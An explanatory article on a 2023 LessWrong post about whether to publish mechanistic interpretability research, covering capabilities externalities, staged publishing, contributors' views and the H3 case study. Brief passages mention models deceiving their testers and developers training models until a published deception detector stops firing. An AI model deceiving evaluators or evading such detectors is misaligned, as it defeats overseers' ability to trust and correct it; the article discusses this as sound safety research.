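# Hobbhahn and Chan on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research

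## The 2023 post and the considerations it weighs

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A neural network is a program built from large tables of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are right. The engineers who train a network don't write the resulting procedure themselves, and they usually cannot tell how it arrives at an answer. Many artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers want to find out, partly because a model that behaves well in tests might still be deceiving its testers, and examining its internal parts might reveal the deception.

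People who understand a machine are also better placed to make it more powerful. On 21 April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan raised this problem in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. They asked to what extent interpretability findings "can increase capabilities faster than alignment". Here, "capabilities" means both what an AI system can do and research meant to increase it. "Alignment" means both making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and research meant to achieve that. When research done for another purpose, here safety, increases capabilities, the increase is called a capabilities externality.

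Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that whether to publish depends on the project. They suggested showing riskier work to a few trusted people first, a policy they called differential publishing.

### The authors and the occasion

Hobbhahn and Chan had both done mechanistic interpretability research themselves. At the time, Hobbhahn was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen and working part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. He had also written about mechanistic interpretability on LessWrong, according to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He took part in the programme's winter 2022–23 cohort and co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research in May. Chan was a doctoral student at Berkeley and tested large language models at ARC Evals, now called METR. He had previously done interpretability research at Redwood Research, another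 safety organisation, according to his METR page.

One of Chan's projects illustrates what the field does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to do modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. They then analysed the trained networks to find out how they did the addition.

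The networks had learned to add by rotating around a circle, so sums that pass a full turn wrap around automatically. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, where the user adds lengths along a straight line.

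In symbols, the network's task is to add a and b and give the remainder after division by some number P. The website for the grokking paper sets out three steps:

1. The network turns each number into a rotation, with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and likewise for b. Here w is a multiple of 2π/P, so that P steps lead back to the start.
2. The middle layers combine the two rotations, using the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its partner for the sine.
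3. For every possible answer c the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the right answer, so that is the answer it gives.

The network does this at several values of w at once. Nanda and colleagues checked the account against the weights and the numbers the network produces as it runs, and deleted parts of the computation to see what stopped working. Knowing the method then let them explain the "grokking" of the title, in which networks like these first memorise their training examples and much later, seemingly all of a sudden, get new sums right. They tracked the circular mechanism during training and found that it had been growing gradually all along, before the network discarded what it had memorised.

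In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced H3, a new building block for language models, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They motivated its design with tasks taken from interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic. Chan later recalled, in a comment on the September 2023 LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that H3 was one of the reasons for the April post. As Chan remembered it, safety researchers on Twitter were concerned that interpretability had produced a capabilities advance, and their concern led to the conversation with Hobbhahn.

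### Why publish at all

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with five reasons for openness. Alignment is probably hard, so solving it will likely take many people who coordinate and combine different approaches, which secrecy makes much harder. Newcomers and people with few connections can only build on work they can read. Publication also gives legitimacy. It is the obvious way for an unknown researcher to get an organisation's attention, academics need it for their careers, and organisations can point to it when they deal with funders. It also builds a movement, since people outside the alignment field may take an interest if they keep seeing the work at machine learning conferences. Finally, people who expect others to read their work explain it better, check it more carefully and get feedback on it.

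They add that interpretability suits academic venues unusually well because it is less speculative than other safety work and overlaps with established fields. The addition paper supports this, since the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave Nanda and colleagues an oral presentation.

Fewer of these benefits require publishing to the whole world than the list suggests. Hobbhahn and Chan say later in the post that most of a project's direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community of researchers on similar topics, and that the other benefits are vaguer or more personal. Sending a draft to the right few dozen people would keep much of the coordination and feedback, but it wouldn't attract newcomers, advance careers or draw outside interest. The case for wide release therefore depends heavily on the value of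 a bigger field.

Hobbhahn and Chan consider publication "robustly positive" as long as it does not advance capabilities more than alignment. Most of the post deals with this condition, which is hard to check in advance.

### Three routes from interpretability to capabilities

Their basic concern is that understanding a system better usually makes it easier to improve, as a better understanding of biology led to better medicine. They see three ways this could happen.

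An interpretability project might produce a capabilities insight directly, for example if a change meant to make a network easier to understand also makes it work better. In April 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. Their closest example was the SoLU paper, in which Anthropic researchers changed the formula that a network's artificial neurons apply to their inputs. The change did not improve performance, but it showed that a network can be made somewhat easier to interpret while performing almost as well.

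A finding might also give someone else an idea. Hobbhahn and Chan cited two recent capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts what followed it. H3 is an example of work inspired in this way.

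The last route is faster iteration. A company that wants its model to acquire some concept ordinarily trains the model further, tests its behaviour, adjusts something and tries again. If a tool could reliably show whether the concept had formed inside the network, or which group of parts was responsible for it, each round would take less time. This would be true even if the tool's inventors had no idea how to build better models. Hobbhahn and Chan describe this route as a possibility and do not name any team that had taken it.

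Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that most capability advances had come from high-level insights plus trial and error, and they thought that work on interpreting particular networks had contributed to very few of them. They also note that most people in machine learning either want more capable systems for their own sake or have job and publication incentives to build them. A widely read paper therefore reaches mostly people with little interest in using it for safety, even if alignment researchers read it more closely.

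### Why a harmless record may prove little

Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability's thin record of advancing capabilities may not be reassuring. They consider it likely that its usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools yield better insights, which help with both. If that is right, interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it was too far behind the state of the art to do much for anything, and this "could change once it catches up".

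The claim can be written as C = kA, where A is how much a piece of research helps alignment, C is how much it helps capabilities, and k is a fixed number. Knowing k would help researchers decide whether to publish, but when A is close to zero, so is C, whatever k is. A decade of interpretability papers that helped nobody build a better model would therefore be compatible with either a tiny or an enormous k. Researchers can only distinguish between these possibilities by looking at work that clearly helps alignment, and there was not much of that in 2023.

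The claim is a judgement, which the post doesn't back with measurements. It is also in slight tension with the post's advice to sort projects by how much they help alignment relative to capabilities, since all projects would come out equal if k were the same for each. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves expect k to vary. They think foundational insights are riskier than methods that only detect something inside a network, because foundational insights can change how people design and train models. The claim is probably best read as a rough generalization about the field, with exceptions that researchers can sometimes spot beforehand, though the post doesn't specify how often.

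### Lesser risks, and reasons to accept the risk

Three other dangers get a mention, all of which the authors consider much less important than capabilities externalities.

Hobbhahn and Chan call one risk of publishing leaking the alignment test set. Suppose researchers publish a good method for detecting deception in a model. A developer can then train the model until the detector stops going off. This might remove the deception, but it might also leave kinds of deception that the detector's inventors never thought of, in a model that now passes the test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want to keep some safety evaluations in reserve, much as a teacher keeps exam questions out of the homework. The worry applies most strongly to detection methods, which can be poor candidates for publication for this reason even though Hobbhahn and Chan rate them as fairly safe on capabilities grounds.

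Another danger is hype, because finding out what goes on inside a neural network is fascinating and may draw more people into AI. Hobbhahn and Chan expect this effect to be small compared with the excitement over new models, and it could help if it moves some researchers from capabilities to interpretability. The remaining danger is that future AI systems will read the literature on how they work and how people test them. Developers can filter the text a model is given, but no filter is likely to catch everything.

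Hobbhahn and Chan also consider what happens if researchers don't publish, and they sketch two arguments for publishing despite a real externality. The first is that the eventual catastrophe may come from deceptive models, and dealing with deception may require understanding what models compute internally. If both are true, slower interpretability research would be worse than somewhat faster capabilities. The second is that interpretability may be especially good at attracting people to the field, which would strengthen the case for publishing. Someone who doubts either premise about deception has much less reason to accept the tradeoff.

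The other argument is that capabilities built on understanding are better than capabilities built on scale and guesswork. Their example is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A breakthrough on superposition might make transformers both cheaper to run and easier to interpret, and a world with such models could be safer than one where companies got the same performance by brute force. But Hobbhahn and Chan add that other people would quickly combine or modify the new design by trial and error, and much of the interpretability would be lost. The benefit would last only as long as developers had some reason to preserve it.

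### Irreversibility and heavy tails

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that the default should be caution. A researcher can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one, because readers will have saved copies, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have one, and someone could rebuild the method from memory even if every copy vanished. Withholding a result also has drawbacks, since other alignment researchers go without it, but these end once it is released.

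They also expect the effects of research to be heavy-tailed, meaning that most findings change almost nothing and a few, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, change a great deal. A small number of publishing decisions therefore account for most of the total impact. They warn that someone who has published five minor things without causing harm should not conclude that a major publication will also go well.

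Five harmless publications in a row are only weak evidence that publishing is safe, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1 publication in 100 does serious harm. The chance that five in a row are harmless is then 0.99⁵, or about 95%, compared with 100% if no publication ever did harm. A researcher who initially gave these two possibilities equal odds would, after five harmless publications, put about 49% on the 1-in-100 rate and 51% on no harm. At the 1-in-100 rate, it would take about 300 publications for the chance that all were harmless to fall to 5%. These figures assume that every publication carries the same risk. If minor papers are safer than major ones, as Hobbhahn and Chan believe, a run of harmless minor papers is even weaker evidence that a major one is safe.

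The size of the rare outcome matters as much as its frequency. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 publications out of 100 each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 1,000 units of harm. The average publication then does about 9 units of harm, although 95% of researchers who publish five papers will see only good results. If the hundredth paper instead does 1,000 units of good, the average publication does about 11 units of good, but those 95% of researchers see the same results as before.

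Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that the upsides are heavy-tailed too, which makes the argument hard to use in practice. They again use superposition as an example. A breakthrough could hugely improve our understanding of language models, but it could also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. In a footnote, they guess that much would depend on the form of the solution. A coding scheme that untangles a network's features would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that let researchers read such features everywhere in the network.

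## Three answers: publish nearly everything, publish by degrees, or close the research

Hobbhahn and Chan are cautious, but they would release risky work in stages rather than keep it secret. They also asked several alignment researchers for their views and published the replies with the post, and readers added more views in the comments. Some of these people would publish almost everything, while others would keep the research inside a trusted group, at least once it becomes powerful enough to matter.

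### Publishing by degrees

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* lists four ways to publish, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. Send a private document to a small circle of people who would benefit from it and can keep it confidential. This circle usually leaves out newcomers.
2. Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which probably have a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue.
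3. Put a paper on arXiv, the free online archive that machine learning researchers use. Academics usually don't count blog posts as research, however good they are.
4. Submit the paper to a leading conference, which brings academic reputation and a wider, more mixed readership.

The steps can overlap, because a post meant only for LessWrong may reach a conference-sized audience. Most LessWrong posts have few readers, but Neel Nanda's grokking work spread widely among academic interpretability researchers after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

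How widely researchers should share a result depends on what kind of result it is. Hobbhahn and Chan rank foundational insights as the riskiest, ahead of detection techniques such as probing, in which researchers train a small separate program to read information from a network's internal activity. They consider further evidence for something already known the least risky. An example is one more circuit, a group of internal parts that together carry out a task.

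Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers who are unsure where their project falls to ask someone more senior, but they tell beginners not to worry much about a first project. Some newcomers become paralysed because they think their idea is too dangerous to share. Hobbhahn and Chan think a first attempt, especially one without a mentor, is very unlikely to do a lot of harm. This is consistent with their general caution, since the results they fear are rare and a beginner is unlikely to produce one.

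Staged release is attractive because a few informed people can look for dangerous uses while the author can still hold the result back. If they find none, the only loss is a delay for alignment researchers outside the group. But Hobbhahn and Chan don't limit that delay or say who should decide when it ends, so a nervous author could leave a useful result in a private document for years. Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cites the post among several recommendations to publish selectively and concentrate on lower-risk areas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed how to communicate results with the least risk of misuse as an open question.

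### Publishing nearly everything

One invited contributor, named only as Richard, thinks publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work is straightforwardly good. Richard ranks the danger so far below other concerns that objections to publishing seem more like following a moral rule than estimating consequences. Richard thinks even people who want such rules have bigger priorities, such as the relationship between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

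Nanda also wants to publish and is "pretty opposed to secrecy", but cares more about which projects researchers choose. If publishing a project's results would do harm, the researcher should probably have chosen one with a clearer benefit for alignment. Nanda wants interpretability to reward true findings about models, and would be sad if people in the field gained status by making models perform better. Withholding the occasional paper would do little to change that.

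Nanda thinks "do no harm" is too strict a standard, because a large field will have to include academics who are excited about capabilities. Nanda suggests that researchers instead ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without also improving anyone's understanding of models. Tracking indirect effects, such as a discovery that someone else later builds on, is in Nanda's view too difficult and would paralyse people. Hobbhahn and Chan use superposition as an example of a breakthrough that could greatly advance capabilities, while Nanda calls it one of the field's biggest open problems and thinks a better understanding of it is well worth the externalities.

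Nanda would even like to see researchers use interpretability in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This would probably make models more capable and better aligned, but it might also break the interpretability techniques and leave failures that are harder to notice, the danger Hobbhahn and Chan describe as leaking the alignment test set. Nanda wants to try it anyway because people need to find out which of these happens.

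Stephen Casper, another invited contributor, doubts that interpretability is the right category to ask about. Any basic research into how machine learning works could have the same side effects, and different kinds of interpretability research probably have very different ones. Casper points out that RLHF, an alignment technique, was already changing the world and had prompted hasty debates about whether it was a good idea. Many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which Casper counts as a reason to publish them, though tools for editing models and some new architectures are exceptions.

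Casper adds that people who take on risky work should have no financial stake in the outcome, and that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all, because other people can misuse or copy it. This second point is a good objection to starting a dangerous project and planning to keep it private. It is less helpful if alignment requires the dangerous insight, as the advocates of closure expect.

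A commenter with mathematics students at the University of Melbourne argued that openness would help recruit researchers. They said that largely the same people could do interpretability or capabilities research, and that the academics among them would publish one or the other. The commenter expected recruits to drift towards work that serves both purposes and to weaken LessWrong's influence over how the field publishes, but still thought this better than leaving them in capabilities research. Another commenter replied that prestige from capabilities researchers is a "poisoned well", since they will give the most credit to work that helps them go faster.

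More recent arguments for openness are based on the need for others to check research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "extreme transparency", in which researchers register their plans in advance and release their data, saved models and evaluation software from the start. The reasoning comes from safety engineering, where standards require evidence that others can fully review, because a hidden error can be dangerous in itself. If the policy applied to everything, it would conflict with Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to keep some tests in reserve, because outsiders can't inspect an evaluation that developers must not see unless someone selects the outsiders.

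Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also defend open research, though they accept that some details are dangerous. If researchers publish the mechanism a model uses to refuse harmful requests, an attacker with access to the model can write requests that don't activate it. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to help developers fix weaknesses in deployed models before describing them publicly. But they see dual use as a problem for how people deploy and evaluate interpretability, not a reason to restrict the research. Their advice addresses attackers who want to defeat a safeguard on an existing model. Fixing weaknesses before publication doesn't stop a company from using interpretability to build a stronger model.

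### The argument from relative numbers

The simplest argument for openness in the comments is that publishing should speed up interpretability by a much larger proportion than capabilities, because very few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities. The commenter thought that only strong evidence that interpretability is useful for capabilities could overturn this argument.

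Some invented figures show how strong the argument could be. Suppose a paper speeds up interpretability by 5% and capabilities by 0.05%. The first speedup is 100 times the second, so publishing does net harm only if each extra 1% of capabilities speed does more than 100 times as much harm as each extra 1% of interpretability speed does good. Someone who thinks it does ten times as much should still publish.

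Besides the headcounts, these figures depend on the assumption that the paper gives each field the same total help. With 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a 5% speedup for the first group and a 0.05% speedup for the second each add the work of five people. But an idea can help 10,000 people as easily as 100. If a discovery about transformers made everyone in both fields 5% faster, publishing would do more harm than good whenever h exceeded g.

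So the argument also depends on interpretability papers being of little use to most capabilities researchers. The commenter believed this, reasoning that improving how networks are trained is hard, that many people are already trying many things, and that research with another aim is unlikely to improve it by accident. Advocates of closing the research reject this premise, at least for the better interpretability they expect in future.

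Under Hobbhahn and Chan's staged approach, the alternative to publishing may be sharing the paper privately. Suppose a trusted circle could get four of the five percentage points without any help to capabilities. Publishing would then add only one point for interpretability while still adding 0.05 points for capabilities, and it would do more harm than good if h were more than 20 times g. The argument from numbers therefore gets weaker as a small circle can do more by itself.

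Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, objects to trading one speed against the other at all. In *A note about differential technological development*, which Hobbhahn and Chan list as related work, Soares supposes that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

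If AGI is 26 years away in this model, there is just enough time to finish the slow pieces. If research brings AGI forward by two years, they can't be finished in the remaining 24, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the fast part. No gain in the fast part makes up for this, and h is effectively unlimited compared with g. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm in the model.

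The single paper in the earlier example, which raises capabilities speed by 0.05% for the whole period, would bring AGI forward by about five days in 26 years. About 80 such papers would use up the one spare year. Soares's argument is therefore stronger when applied to the habits of a whole field than to any one publication.

It also matters whether interpretability is work that many people can share or slow, sequential work. Soares's clearest example of the first kind is understanding an artificial mind with good transparency tools. A commenter replied that some interpretability is sequential, such as finding the best way to interpret transformers in the first place. If so, publishing could save some of the time that Soares thinks is scarce. Another commenter asked Soares for numbers, arguing that almost everything researchers do affects AI timelines a little and that other effects may often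 be larger.

Both sides of the argument from numbers agreed that publishing norms could matter. One opponent guessed that norms like those in the post could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and so raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. The original commenter accepted that norms might substantially affect capabilities, but said they might substantially affect interpretability too, and thought the proposed caution would make catastrophe more likely overall.

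### Closing the research

In an invited answer, Soares describes using "magic coordination powers" to create a large interpretability community that shared its research freely among its members and withheld it from everyone else, an arrangement called research closure. Members would also promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

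Soares proposed something milder for the real world of 2023. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a separate post by Soares from that year, supports interpretability research and accepts that the field needs to grow and that closing the research would hinder that growth. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities. But if the field becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, Soares expects it to find serious capabilities improvements before it saves anyone, and says it will have to become private before then. Soares also thinks that stopping open publication of direct capabilities research is much more important.

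The contributor who signed as Lucius described more concretely how good interpretability would have to become. He is evidently Lucius Bushnaq, a physicist by training who has worked on interpretability at Apollo Research. Bushnaq thinks alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any automatic training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Anyone who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models, since people had found the existing designs largely by guesswork. On this view, interpretability research has done no harm so far because it is still weak, a worry that Hobbhahn and Chan share.

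A comment under Soares's post gives another reason the past may be a poor guide. The trial and error behind most past improvements becomes more expensive as models get larger, so researchers may look for cheaper sources of ideas, and interpretability would be an obvious one.

James Payor argued in the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post that too much was already public. Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but expected its publication to have been "pretty harmful", while acknowledging that not much had happened yet in either direction. Payor fears a pattern in which researchers come to understand a network and someone uses that understanding to build a better or larger one that again nobody understands, which would remove the safety benefit but keep the extra capability.

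Someone answered that work like the transformer circuits papers could also draw many researchers into excellent interpretability research. Payor replied that such work had also inspired new architectures, and that wide attention favours capabilities, which are easier to improve than to understand and have more people and money behind them. Payor would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

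### Whether anyone can tell insights apart in advance

Staged release only works if researchers can judge a result's likely uses before other people have tried it. One commenter compared AI research to a single "tech tree", the chart in strategy games that shows which inventions lead to which. The commenter doubted that neural network theory divides into one branch for building strong AI and another for directing it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into branches for bombs and reactors. Some insights may help alignment slightly more, but people would often learn which ones only years after publication.

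If that is right, grading projects achieves little, and researchers have to either open or close the whole field. Induction heads, which later helped inspire H3, show why grading is difficult. Anthropic's researchers were explaining how existing transformers work, and an induction head is a circuit, so a reviewer might have classed the result as one more circuit or as a foundational insight.

The commenter who argued from relative numbers thought people could recognise at least the clearest dangers. On this view, physicists had good reason to keep quiet about a specific result that would help someone build a bomb, but withholding physics in general because it might lead to one would have made no difference. An opponent replied that the scientists who first worked on nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either. Nanda's test is closer to the first view, since it covers only direct help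 and deliberately leaves out the longer chains of influence that nobody can predict.

### Whether progress comes from insights or tools

The commenter 1a3orn thought that Soares underestimated the downside of secrecy by treating interpretability as mostly theoretical. Interpretability also produces software, and 1a3orn argued that "technology becomes good because it is used". Cars and guns improved through many small changes, and PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, improved as thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation and rewrote parts of it.

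If interpretability depends on one big insight, a closed group might find it without losing much by being closed. But if it depends on an excellent software package that everyone who trains networks uses, a closed group has hardly any of the users who would make the package good. The need for these users also undermines Hobbhahn and Chan's suggestion that most of a project's direct benefit comes from a small community of alignment researchers, which may be true of a paper's ideas but quite wrong about a tool.

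1a3orn accepts that open tools would probably advance capabilities. As an illustration, 1a3orn supposes that in five years capabilities might be six months further along than they would have been without any interpretability tools, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and would do so. 1a3orn prefers that world to one where capabilities arrive six months later and no such tools exist. Soares could accept the same figures and still prefer the second world, if the extra six months were needed for work that can't be sped up.

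A supporter of 1a3orn's argument expected openness to steer capabilities towards models that people can understand, which they saw as good for alignment. The reply was that someone could build an AGI from well-understood components and still not understand the whole. An engineer can know what every transistor in a chip does without knowing what a program running on it will do. Better tools help only if they explain the whole system. 1a3orn also admitted that the picture of many small improvements might be wrong or incomplete.

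### Whether a trusted circle can work

Bushnaq noted that organisations had little infrastructure for discussing sensitive research with each other, and wanted to build some before anyone needed it. That could mean vetting people and having them sign non-disclosure agreements, or at least promise to keep results private. Otherwise, researchers might have to work out these arrangements near the end, when time matters most.

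A commenter under Soares's post proposed a similar plan. Researchers would "go dark" once they felt they were making real progress, and then work only with people under NDAs. Central lists would show which people and organisations others considered trustworthy, standard security levels would govern what researchers could tell each other, and a private forum might replace the public one. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient and asked for ideas that would slow it less.

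Advocates of openness deny that such a circle could replace a public field. Someone asked Payor how sharing within a local cluster would work outside a single organisation, and whether anyone had tried it. Payor replied that the idea was mostly meant for a single research group, and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. Payor wondered about a version of LessWrong or arXiv where authors choose their readers and readers legally promise not to use the work for capabilities without the authors' permission. Independents would also need a way to find groups they trust, and Payor couldn't picture the whole arrangement working. Nobody else in the thread could say how it would serve independents either. To be let in, a newcomer would have to produce good work without seeing what the members already knew.

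## Whether interpretability research has made AI more capable or safer

Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about how much interpretability research had already helped capabilities. The best-documented case is H3, which began with Anthropic's discovery of induction heads.

### What an induction head does

If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) gives the example of a cat that sat on a mat. When "The cat" appears again, induction heads favour "sat on the mat" as the continuation. The head copies from the current text, so it can repeat sequences that never appeared in the training data.

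The simplest version needs two layers of a transformer. A head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, so B is marked as having followed A. When A appears again, a head in the second layer finds the token marked as following A, which is B, and makes B more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its input without any change to its parameters (adjustable weights). An experiment in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this for artificial token sequences. With all their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still did better than chance. Switching off the same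 number of other heads did little damage.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training time needed for an induction head to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input's length.

### How H3 used the finding

Transformers are expensive on long texts because their attention layers compare every token with every earlier one. For a text of n tokens, the work grows as n², so doubling the text quadruples it. State space models avoid this by reading a text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size:

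x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i  
y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i is the summary after that token, and y_i is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The fast Fourier transform, a standard mathematical shortcut, lets a computer process a training text of n tokens in about n log n steps. For 1,000 tokens, n² is 1 million and n log n is about 10,000 (using base-2 logarithms), so n² is about 100 times larger. For a million tokens, it is about 50,000 times larger. These figures don't account for how well each method suits the hardware, and in 2022 state space models still ran slower than transformers in practice.

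They also predicted text less well. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests based on the induction-head research. In one, a special marker appears twice and the model must recall the token that followed it the first time. In the other, the model sees a list of pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the letters again, and must give the number paired with that letter. If the letter is "a", the answer is 2.

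Existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3 to have both. Its core formula is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three versions of the input and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In the example, the formula works as follows:

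1. The shift part, SSM_shift, holds recent tokens, so when 2 arrives it still has "a".
2. Multiplying by V combines the two and lets 2 through because it came after "a".
3. The diagonal part, SSM_diag, stores the 2 for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" comes up again, multiplying by Q releases the 2.

The shift part does roughly the job of the first head in the transformer's two-layer mechanism, since both make the previous token available.

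H3 almost matched attention on the two tests and came close on ordinary text. The table gives test accuracy for two-layer models and perplexity for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
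| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | |

The hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text (lower is better), compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

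### How much of H3 came from interpretability

H3 is good evidence that interpretability can help capabilities researchers. Fu and colleagues used the tests to find a weakness, changed the design to fix it, and got better results on real text. Gated State Spaces was 3.4 points behind the transformer, and H3 reduced the gap to 0.4.

But Gated State Spaces, which had scored barely better than guessing on the marker test, reached 19.8 with two attention layers, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6 and better than the transformer. So someone who had never heard of induction heads could have got most of the H3 hybrid's advantage by adding two attention layers to an existing model. The comparison covers only one model size, but it suggests that H3's redesign mattered much less once a model had some attention.

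Interpretability helped state space models predict text better, but it didn't make H3 efficient on long texts. Earlier state space models already had training time that scaled as n log n with text length, and Fu and colleagues needed a separate piece of engineering, FlashConv, to make H3 run efficiently on graphics chips.

Later researchers built on H3. Hyena, from 2023, replaces attention with long filters over the text and multiplications like H3's. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes an acknowledgement by the Hyena researchers that their work "would not have been possible without" a list of influences that included research on induction heads and the grokking paper Chan had co-written. Based, from 2024, combines an approximation of attention that takes less computation with exact attention over a short stretch of recent text. Its designers were also trying to improve recall.

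An acknowledgement is weaker evidence than a comparison like the one for hybrids, because people thank others for ideas they might have found another way. For example, Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the pairs test, published years before anyone described induction heads, so researchers could have noticed the weakness without interpretability. But induction heads gave them a strong reason to think the weakness mattered for language.

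### The 2023 argument about H3

The September 2023 case study's author had previously considered the risk that interpretability research would make AI more capable mostly theoretical. They doubted that H3 or Hyena would make powerful AI arrive much sooner, or that such designs would become the state of the art. But H3 convinced them that better understanding also leads to more capable systems, which they called a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. They also thought secrecy would have serious downsides, and remained unsure whether publishing was worth the risk.

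Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability in other capabilities papers before, but that, as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models got bigger. Chan pointed to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human ideas about a problem. When someone asked which additions to neural networks had survived, apart from attention, the answer included better ways of encoding each token's position in the text.

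As in the April post, Chan didn't take a mostly harmless record as proof that publishing is safe.

Another commenter objected that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. The commenter thought that more and better papers had used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and knew of only one new alignment method that had come from it, activation addition. Researchers using this method record a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, then add the difference to its activity as it writes to push its answers in one direction. Others suggested more examples, including a related technique inspired by research on a model trained to play the board game Othello.

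Like Payor, the commenter thought that general research into transformers would mostly help capabilities, because they are easier to improve and more people work on them. The commenter thought research into a model's values would be more likely to help alignment. Someone replied that capabilities being easier to improve might not support this conclusion. If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable if there are hardly any others.

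Someone else thought it unfair to judge ambitious interpretability by whether it has produced new alignment methods, since most of it wasn't trying to solve a specific problem in current models. That is a reasonable defence, but it could equally explain why the research hasn't produced capabilities advances.

### Whether Chan's reply still holds

Chan's reply is harder to defend now because developers still use layers like H3's, which need less computation than attention. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, introduced Mamba, a state space model whose basic block combines H3's with another standard component. One of their tests was an induction-head task. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 replace all but a few of a transformer's attention layers with layers from Mamba's successor. The largest has 56 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest H3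 hybrid. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses a different replacement for attention in three out of every four layers, which also reduces computation.

The case study's author was probably too quick to dismiss this type of design, and designs from at least one line of research that credited interpretability still work at much larger scale. It is much less clear that interpretability was necessary. The larger models are hybrids, and in hybrids H3's advantage over the older design was only 0.2 points. Mamba also added important new ideas. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use a similar design.

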